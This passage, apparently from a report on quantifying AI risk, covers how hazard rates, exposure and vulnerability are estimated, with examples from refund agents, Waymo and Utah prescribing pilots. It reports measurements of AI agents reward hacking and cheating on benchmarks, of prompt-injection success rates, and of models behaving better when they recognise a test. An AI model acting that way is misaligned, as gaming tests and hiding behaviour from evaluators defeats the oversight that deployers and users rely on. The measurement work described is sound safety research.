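The two methods complement each other. Pan, Hong and Xie's levels help to trace what broke, while the aspects can also reveal harm from a system that works as intended. Neither method guarantees a complete list. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can create failure paths missing from their designers' diagrams, and they recommend leaving ample room in the estimate for unforeseen risks.

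### Deciding what counts as an event

Suppose the refund agent pays the right customer the right amount without looking up the order. The shop has lost nothing, but the agent could pay a fraudster the next day by taking the same shortcut. Pan, Hong and Xie would count the payment as a failure, because their definition covers unacceptable processes as well as incorrect outcomes. If the agent instead passed the case to a human because it lacked information, they would count that as a success. A shop that recorded such handovers as failures would report a higher failure rate for a careful agent than for one that guesses correctly.

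The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating in its tests as going outside the permitted scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model monitor reads the full record of each run and labels both the run and its individual actions. The run labels and action labels give different rates. If an agent takes 50 actions in each run and cheats once in every tenth run, it cheats in 10% of runs and 0.2% of actions.

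Monitors make mistakes in both directions. Let r be the true rate, s the share of real events that the monitor catches and f the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake. Then

share flagged = s × r + f × (1 − r).

Suppose the refund agent's true error rate is 0.2%, and the monitor catches 90% of errors (s) but also flags 1% of correct payments (f). It then flags 1.18% of all requests, nearly six times the true error rate. The shop can correct for this with r = (share flagged − f) / (s − f), but only if it knows f very precisely. If it believed f was 1.2% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be negative. Having staff review everything the monitor flags is safer, because it removes the false alarms and leaves only missed errors to distort the estimate. AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some instances. This is reasonable as long as false alarms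 are rare, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them.

### Measuring the rate

Some people dispute that software has a failure rate. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically. A design flaw causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, until somebody changes the design. For example, if the refund agent misreads order numbers that begin with a zero, it may misread nearly all of them.

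Some of the shop's customers have such order numbers, and a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the shop can still measure the failure rate it needs to estimate its losses. But Khlaaf is right that counting failures does not reveal the flaw behind them, and the shop has to diagnose that flaw to reduce its losses.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's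 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These percentages estimate how often each model cheats in scenarios like Gray Swan's, which record whether a model takes a shortcut. Plenty of ordinary tasks offer no shortcut worth taking. The rate per task in real use is therefore

share of tasks with a shortcut × probability of cheating when there is one.

Suppose a company gives its agent 10,000 tasks a month and 5% of them offer a comparable shortcut. At Gray Swan's rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat 4 times a month and Gemini 3.8 Flash 314 times. If half of the tasks offered one, the figures would be 40 and 3,140. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents meet such chances many times a day. That is plausible, but the number of chances depends on the company's work, and the tracker's percentages do not include it.

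The comparison between the models is more reliable than either forecast because both models took the same test. But an average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. More runs of the same scenarios would make the 0.8% estimate more precise but wouldn't show how the model would behave in a new scenario.

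The measured rate of misbehavior can depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, cheated in 4.1% of runs at Gray Swan, but its cheating probability was 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These figures could both be right, since the tests used different tasks. A company should prefer the test whose tasks are more like its own work.

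The tracker's rates also use different denominators. For prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system reads, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a 2.3% chance that at least one of up to 15 attacks succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and a 94.3% chance for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, the chance per attack would be about 0.16% for the Google model and 17% for the Nvidia one. This conversion is rough because attackers learn from each attempt, but using 2.3% as the rate per attack in the risk equation would overstate the number of successes almost fifteenfold.

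### Grading severity

Severity here means the size of the event itself, not the vulnerability of those it reaches. An analyst can keep the two apart by giving each size of event its own rate. The refund agent makes 100 wrong payments a month, with an average size of $120, and they might be distributed like this:

| Size of wrong payment | Number a month | Rate per request | Average size | Total paid wrongly |
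|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 70 | 0.0014 | $30 | $2,100 |
| $50 to $500 | 27 | 0.00054 | $200 | $5,400 |
| Over $500 | 3 | 0.00006 | $1,500 | $4,500 |

Payments over $500 make up 3% of the errors but more than a third of the money paid in error. A test of 1,000 requests would turn up about two wrong payments, with a 94% chance that neither is over $500. The test could therefore give the shop a fair estimate of how often the agent errs but a poor estimate of how much those errors cost.

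Most hazards have no price, so assessors use bands with written descriptions. In Khlaaf's example, a language model's biased output harms some groups more than others. The severity is "critical", which covers discrimination or incitement that may injure several people, and the likelihood is "occasional", which covers probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Wisakanto and colleagues also use bands, each typically spanning a factor of ten, because new kinds of AI failure have too little history to support a precise probability. Bands reflect this uncertainty, but they are too coarse for some decisions. If Khlaaf's probabilities referred to individual requests, "occasional" would mean anything from 50 to 5,000 events a month for a system with the refund agent's traffic.

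### Estimating rates too low to observe

The most serious events are often too rare for a test to catch. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to any question and receives a million questions a day, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. A test of 10,000 questions would miss the problem 99% of the time. Asking more questions soon becomes too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get more information from each one.

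One way to estimate how often a model misbehaves is to ask it the same question many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. Most of the requests it appeared to refuse therefore had a small chance of getting a harmful answer.

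Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability of a query. They use it to predict how risky the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test. Their method first turns each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. According to the theory of extreme values, the share S of queries with a score above ψ often falls off in a regular way at the top end:

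log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend it. Among n queries, the highest score should be about the level that only 1 in n exceeds, so S = 1/n and

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Turning the score back into a probability gives

−log p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a probability of 1 in 10^6 and the riskiest in a thousand has 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will fall by another third, to 2.67 (a probability of about 1 in 460), for the riskiest query in ten thousand, and then to 1.78 (about 1 in 60) for the riskiest in a hundred thousand. Both probabilities are higher than any in the test,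 where the maximum was 1 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also produced underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error in safety work, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

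For most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling whole answers. When they did sample answers, from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. That task was easier, though, because they sampled at most 500 answers per query and so could not measure probabilities much below 1 in 500.

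The probability for the worst query is not the hazard rate. The rate in the risk equation is the average elicitation probability over all the queries that users send, and a single terrible query hardly changes it if almost nobody asks it. Jones and colleagues come closer to the rate with what they call aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

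When all the probabilities are small, this is roughly their sum, or n times the average. From 1,000 queries, the method predicted aggregate risk with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. That is accurate enough to distinguish a hazard of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million, but far too rough to tell whether a new safeguard has halved the rate.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of measuring each elicitation probability with a technique called importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding to its internal activations the average difference between those for harmful and harmless examples. The unsafe version misbehaves often enough to count. Each harmful answer x then gets a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one:

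estimate = (1/k) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x),

where k is the number of answers, p and q are the two probabilities, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, and each is a thousand times less likely under the real model. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to see even one. In the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

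The technique goes wrong if the unsafe version misbehaves in different ways from the real model. If the unsafe version almost never gives a certain kind of harmful answer, that kind will usually be missing from the sample, which makes the estimate too low. When such an answer does appear, its weight is enormous. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the sample is full of failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) likewise finds that existing estimators can return zero, or be consistently too high or too low, for the rarest events. A developer should not take an estimate of zero from such a method as evidence that the hazard is absent.

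*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, so it does not require building an unsafe version. It periodically shifts sampling towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in the rare event, but it still needs the model's internal activations to identify these answers. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot apply it to a closed model without the developer's help. Their experiments also cover only single questions to models that do not reason before answering, whereas an agent has many more chances to go wrong during a long task.

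### Why rates change between the test and real use

All these methods assume that the test queries resemble the real ones, and even small differences can greatly change the result. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a less than one in a million chance of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the most effective rewording, which meant the same thing. A test that includes only one wording of each request could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kind of query changes, and they note that real attackers adapt their queries to the model.

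Scenarios designed to provoke failure tend to make a test rate too high for ordinary use, while evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, makes it too low. In September 2026 Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and found higher rates of evaluation awareness. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its own alignment tests for that model. Evaluators cannot assume that the two biases cancel out, because their sizes differ from model to model.

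OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tries to avoid both by testing models on real conversations. Researchers take past conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated check then counts each kind of misbehaviour. The new model sees ordinary users' requests, and it showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use. The mix of requests is also close to that in real use, so researchers can estimate the rate of misbehaviour per conversation from the count, without guessing how often users create an opportunity for it.

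The researchers applied the method to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at any data on its use. This prevented them from adjusting the method to fit the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, reports that for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of deliberately challenging prompts got the direction right only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Tests that provoke failure are still useful for finding hazards, but this result suggests they shouldn't be used to estimate changes in the real rate.

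The sizes of the predicted rates were less accurate than the directions. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical prediction for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were close to a factor of ten. This is much better than the forecasts of Jones and colleagues for rare misuse, but the simulation's task was easier because it counted events common enough to appear in the sample. A behaviour that occurs once in a hundred million conversations would probably not appear in 1.3 million of them.

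Replaying old conversations also keeps the users' messages fixed. In real use, people may ask a more capable model for different things, and their next message would depend on what the new model had just written. The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and their conversations may differ from other people's. Outside researchers have no access to recent private traffic, but they can replay public collections such as WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI cautions that these users may have left out sensitive topics and that the way people use AI has changed since, so the collection may not show the same failures, or the same rates, as recent private traffic.

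For agents, the simulation also has to imitate the results of tool calls, since replaying a real payment would pay somebody twice. OpenAI has run such a simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Before installing a new version of its agent, the refund shop could replay last month's 50,000 requests with a simulated payment tool and have staff check the payments that differ from the old ones. Staff would also need to check a sample of those that match, because both versions may make the same mistake.

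## Estimating exposure: how much use, and who is within reach

To estimate its monthly losses from the refund agent's errors, the shop needs to know both the agent's error rate and how many requests it will handle. The number of requests is one meaning of "exposure". Analysts also use the word for the conditions in which a system is used, and for the people or assets that a failure could harm.

| Meaning of exposure | Refund agent | Driverless taxi |
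|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | requests per month | miles per month |
| Conditions of use | share of requests that are unusual | share of miles on freeways or at night |
| People and assets within reach | customers' money and records | passengers, other drivers, pedestrians, road workers |

Exposure can mean the amount of use (N in the refund equation), the operating conditions (the exposure rating in ISO 26262), or the assets within reach (the houses on UNDRO's flood plain). A company can change any of these without changing the others. For example, if the shop lets its agent open every customer's record instead of only the current customer's, the agent handles the same requests as before, but a single leak could affect far more people.

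The amount of use needs a unit. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls. The choice matters most when a system changes. Suppose an update makes the refund agent take eight steps per request instead of four, with the same error rate per step. The error rate per request then roughly doubles. The shop can use either unit to calculate its losses, as long as it uses the same one for the hazard rate and the amount of use.

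People who never use an AI system are often within its reach. A driverless taxi, for example, can injure a cyclist who has never ordered one. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* also counts the people whose data a developer collects, the people a model makes judgements about, and the workers who label training data. In one of her examples, a worker has to read hateful material about their own gender identity and suffers lasting mental illness. A log of the finished product's use would not include this harm, because it happens before the product has any users.

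### The operating envelope

A measured failure rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which a developer makes a claim about a system. For the refund agent, it might be requests in English from registered customers, about orders under $500 placed in the last 90 days. A wholesaler's dispute over a bulk order falls outside this envelope, so the shop has no evidence about how often the agent gets such requests wrong.

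Khlaaf takes the idea from self-driving cars, whose developers call the envelope an "operational design domain". A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. She also points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. In her view, a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk without an envelope.

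Her solution is to assess each intended use separately. The assessor works through five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. Combining the categories can reveal a hazard that an overall accuracy figure does not show. For example, a skin cancer classifier may miss more cancers in people with darker skin if its training images under-represent them.

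Customers may still make requests outside the documented envelope, such as asking the refund agent for legal advice. The shop can either block such requests or use its logs to find out how common they are and test the agent on them. Pan, Hong and Xie add that evidence about a system expires when its model, tools or data change.

### Weighting test results by use

Tests designed to provoke failures tend to overstate the rate in ordinary use. To correct for this, an analyst weights the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition arises:

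overall rate = Σ w(c) × r(c),

where w(c) is the share of use in condition c and r(c) is the failure rate there. The refund agent errs on 1 in 1,000 routine requests and 11 in 1,000 unusual ones. A test with equal numbers of both would give an error rate of 0.6%. The shop's logs show that only 10% of requests are unusual, so the rate in use is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.002, or 0.2%, a third of the test result.

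*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the risk of robots and self-driving cars in the same way. Each scenario x has a probability P(x) of occurring in operation, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not. The residual risk is the average of f(x), weighted by P(x). Testers usually have to estimate P(x) with a simulator, and He and colleagues warn that they may underestimate the risk if the simulator differs from the real world. If the shop took its weights from a month when only 5% of requests were unusual, it would predict an error rate of 0.15%, which is a quarter too low. Any condition missing from the logs would get a weight of zero, however dangerous it is.

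Past frequencies are a poor guide to what attackers will do, because attackers adapt to the system. He and colleagues distinguish natural variables, such as the weather, from adversarial ones, such as people trying to defeat a safety measure, and suggest assessing the latter by their reasonable worst case.

### Why counts are not rates

The number of accidents can rise while the rate per mile falls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. If the rate fell in Los Angeles too, the taxis' mileage there must have more than tripled. People need the rate to judge the technology and the count to plan a hospital's emergency services.

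Pan, Hong and Xie analysed a similar problem in the disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, that companies must report when they test self-driving cars on California's public roads. Between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies recorded 479 disengagements. Waymo had the most, with 224, but it also drove by far the most miles and had the lowest rate per mile. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo, but seven times the rate.

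To find out whether the cars were improving, the researchers fitted a Poisson model, a standard model for counts of independent events. For each company, the expected number of disengagements in month t is

miles driven × exp(α + βt).

The mileage is the exposure. The rest of the formula gives the rate per mile, which is multiplied by exp(β) each month, so a negative β means improvement.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope β | Standard error | Change in rate per month |
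|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

The standard errors include a correction for overdispersion, which occurs when counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts. The model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, but for Waymo's monthly counts the ratio of variance to mean was about two. Overdispersion can arise when disengagements cluster in particular months, or when a company changes its routes or fleet. The correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of that ratio, here √2.03, which raises Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016.

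Before the correction, Waymo's slope was 1.9 standard errors below zero, on the edge of conventional statistical significance. Afterwards it was 1.3 standard errors below zero, so chance could easily explain the apparent improvement. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of 1%. Pan, Hong and Xie conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement after the correction. At 7% a month, Cruise's rate would have fallen by about four fifths over the two years.

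The model treats every mile as equally difficult, so a company that moved its tests from busy streets to quiet ones would appear safer even if its software stayed the same. A disengagement also often depends on a human driver deciding to take over, so a dangerous manoeuvre that the driver doesn't notice is not counted.

Most records of AI failures do not allow even this much analysis, because incident databases describe what went wrong but usually don't record how much people used the system. Suppose a database holds 40 reports about one chatbot and 10 about another. If people had 100 million conversations with the first and 5 million with the second, the first has four times as many reports but only a fifth as many per conversation. A reader who saw only the report counts would probably conclude that the first chatbot was worse.

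Pan, Hong and Xie therefore use incident reports to classify the causes of failures, not to calculate failure rates. They call for registries that also publish the number of systems in use, their task-hours or their tool calls. This would improve the denominator of a failure rate, but the number of reports may still be misleading, since journalists are more likely to write about a famous product's mistakes than an obscure one's.

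### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo publishes both its crashes and its mileage. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

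The human figure was harder to estimate than Waymo's own. The company started with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. Local data matter because the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco taxis with Phoenix drivers would shrink the taxis' advantage from 90% to 66%.

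Some parts of a city are also more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3.2. If a taxi company does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2. A company with a rate of 3.2 would match the human average, but would have about half the crash rate of human drivers on the same mix of roads.

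Waymo also raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes, because the US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. For the human rate, Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's own figure is crashes per mile driven by its cars, so comparing it with the number of human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

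The comparison covers injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the taxi. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted by the benchmark. These figures count crashes rather than injured people, so a crash that hurts several people counts once. Waymo assumed that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person when it announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury.

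Some differences in exposure remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the traffic data are yearly averages, so Waymo cannot match the time of day. The comparison understates its taxis' advantage if they do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it fairly measures the effect on current roads but is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

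An independent study also found that Waymo's taxis crash less than human drivers overall. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. In Austin, however, the study found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, while the company's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both results could be correct. Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's taxis crash less than human drivers on the city streets they use, but not evidence about other roads.

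### What the freeway ban changed

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and that the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, but kept its taxis running on city streets.

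The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". This is compatible with an 82% reduction in injury crashes, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a statistical one. Kelety quotes Waymo as saying that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so crash figures would not have included them even if they had covered freeways. The incidents are still evidence about the hazard, because a car that enters a closed lane may hit a worker the next time.

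Conditions on freeways also differ from those on city streets. When Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, one of its engineering directors told Baron (*In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*) that freeway collisions are more severe because cars travel faster, and that construction and police activity can also differ. A low crash rate on San Francisco's streets is therefore weak evidence of how a taxi will behave at a freeway lane closure.

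The California DMV's freeway ban left the software's faults in place but kept it away from the conditions that triggered them. Waymo had already tried to reduce the hazard. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, both because of problems in construction zones. The cars returned to freeways in July, and the problem recurred in November. Removing the exposure is a reasonable response when repeated attempts to fix a hazard have failed.

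All three kinds of exposure changed. Driverless freeway mileage fell to zero, Waymo's remaining miles were all on streets, and freeway construction workers were no longer within reach of its cars. But some of the risk moved elsewhere. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the ban could change the taxis' routes and ride lengths. If a 10-mile freeway trip becomes a 14-mile trip on city streets, a million such trips would involve about 9 injury crashes at Waymo's street rate. The ban lowers the total risk only if the freeway trips would have done more harm than the street trips that replace them. Passengers who switch to human-driven cars face those drivers' crash rates instead.

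The ban also slows the collection of evidence. Waymo can still test on freeways outside California with a specialist behind the wheel, but these tests measure how well the car and the specialist perform together. To estimate how often the car would have failed alone, one must work out what would have happened each time the specialist took over.

### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also limit exposure from the start. Utah is trying this with an AI system from the company Nolla Health, which has prescribed acne treatments without a doctor's visit since October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

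| Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | every prescription, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Next 400 | every prescription, weekly, after the system has issued it |
| After 500 | at least 10% of prescriptions, monthly |

The pilot also limits the conditions of use, and the system can choose from only eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that it may treat only adults with mild to moderate acne, and that pregnancy or a weakened immune system rules a patient out. These restrictions reduce exposure by excluding the people most likely to suffer serious harm. By contrast, review before the prescription goes out covers patients who are already using the system, and gives the physician a chance to stop an error before it does harm.

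Suppose 1 prescription in 200 is unsuitable and each patient receives one prescription. Among the 400 patients in the middle stage, about two would get an unsuitable prescription, and a physician could catch each within about a week. If the system then treats 1,000 new patients a month, about five a month would get an unsuitable prescription, and checking a random 10% of prescriptions would have only a 41% chance of finding any of them. Over a year, the checks would cover 1,200 prescriptions and find about six unsuitable ones. Spot checks can therefore measure the error rate reasonably well, but they do little to protect individual patients.

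The small early stages can also miss rare harms. If a treatment caused a serious reaction in 1 patient in 2,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none among the first 500. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can show whether the system picks a suitable treatment, but not how the treatment affects a patient who uses it for weeks.

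Unlike most AI incident databases, the pilot will produce a denominator. Nolla must send the state monthly reports on the number of patients served and any outcomes it has observed. It must also report how often the reviewing physicians agree with the system, and report harmful events within 24 hours. The agreement rate matters for deciding whether to loosen oversight, because reaching 500 patients shows only that the system has had a chance to fail. HealthDay reports that Utah requires the companies in two other health pilots to get written approval before they reduce human oversight.

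The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, objects that AI should not practise medicine on its own unless it meets the same high standards as humans, and doubts that it can. Nolla's chief executive replies that acne creams carry little risk and that their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. This is a good reason to start with acne, but it would not justify the same schedule for a more dangerous drug. Utah chose longer stages for prescription renewals by another company, Doctronic. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

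### Limiting permissions

An agent's permissions determine much of what it can reach. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and enforcing those limits with a separate mechanism that the agent cannot switch off. They also recommend starting with tasks that need human confirmation and allowing irreversible actions only after the controls have been shown to work in use.

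Capping the refund agent's payments at $500 per order would prevent only 3 of its 100 monthly errors, but those 3 account for 37.5% of the money it wrongly pays out. Any mistakes the shop's staff made on the larger refunds would reduce the savings.

Permissions can also limit the damage from unforeseen failures. An agent that cannot open other customers' records cannot leak them, whether the cause is a bug, a fraudster or a misunderstood instruction. The shop benefits from this limit even if it does not know how likely each cause is.

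### Harms that appear only at scale

Staged release works best when each new user adds about the same risk as the last. Zanotti and colleagues caution that some harms may appear only in wide use. For these harms, the hazard rate depends on the amount of use, so multiplying the rate measured in a pilot by the number of future users gives the wrong answer.

Suppose the chance of harm per user is a + bN, where N is the number of users, a is 1 in 1,000 and b is 1 in 100 million. The expected number of harms is then aN + bN². In a pilot with 1,000 users, the first term gives 1 harm and the second only 0.01, which is too small to notice. With a million users, the first gives 1,000 and the second 10,000. A developer who extrapolated from the pilot would predict about 1,000 harms, less than a tenth of the expected 11,000.

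Shared failures can have this effect. CBS News reports that Waymo's taxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. Ten stalled cars are a nuisance, but hundreds stalled at once could block streets that ambulances need. Similarly, an app that prescribed antibiotics to millions of people could contribute to drug resistance, which no trial of 500 patients would detect.

Zanotti and colleagues see no easy way to detect such effects in advance, and conclude that monitoring has to continue as use grows. A developer can compare the rate of harm per user at each stage of a release and pause the expansion if the rate starts to rise. This would miss harms that appear suddenly above some threshold, or that affect people outside the developer's records.

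## Estimating vulnerability: who is harmed, and how well they recover

An analyst estimating vulnerability assumes that a hazardous event has already reached someone. In the refund example, staff miss 30% of the agent's wrong payments and each missed one costs $120, so the vulnerability is 0.3 × $120, or $36 per wrong payment. It stays at $36 whether the agent makes ten wrong payments a month or a thousand, as long as staff keep catching the same share.

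A person can therefore be highly vulnerable and face no risk, such as someone who would believe any medical advice from a chatbot but has never used one.

### Damage curves

The UNDRO specialists wrote the damage from an event of magnitude x as α(x). Flood analysts plot this function for each type of building, showing the share of the building's value lost at each depth of water. Half a metre of water might destroy a fifth of a bungalow's value, and two metres might destroy half. Earthquake engineers often work in two steps. First, they use a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building suffers a certain level of damage, such as collapse, at each strength of shaking. Then they put a cost on each level of damage and calculate the average loss.

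A vulnerability curve for AI would need a scale for the size of the event, a description of the people it reaches, and records of the harm at each size. For wrong drug doses, the scale could be the dose the chatbot gave divided by the correct dose, with separate curves for patients and pharmacists. A biased or manipulative answer has no obvious scale, so assessors usually use broad bands instead.

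Human checking also changes the shape of the curve. Deeper water does more damage, but a large AI error may be easier to notice than a small one. Suppose the shop's staff look harder at large payments:

| Size of wrong payment | Number a month | Average size | Share staff miss | Average loss per wrong payment | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 70 | $30 | 35% | $10.50 | $735 |
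| $50 to $500 | 27 | $200 | 20% | $40 | $1,080 |
| Over $500 | 3 | $1,500 | 3% | $45 | $135 |

Staff still miss about 30 payments a month, but the shop loses $1,950 instead of $3,600. A payment over $500 is fifty times as large as one under $50, yet its average loss is only about four times as large. More than half of the monthly loss comes from the middle band.

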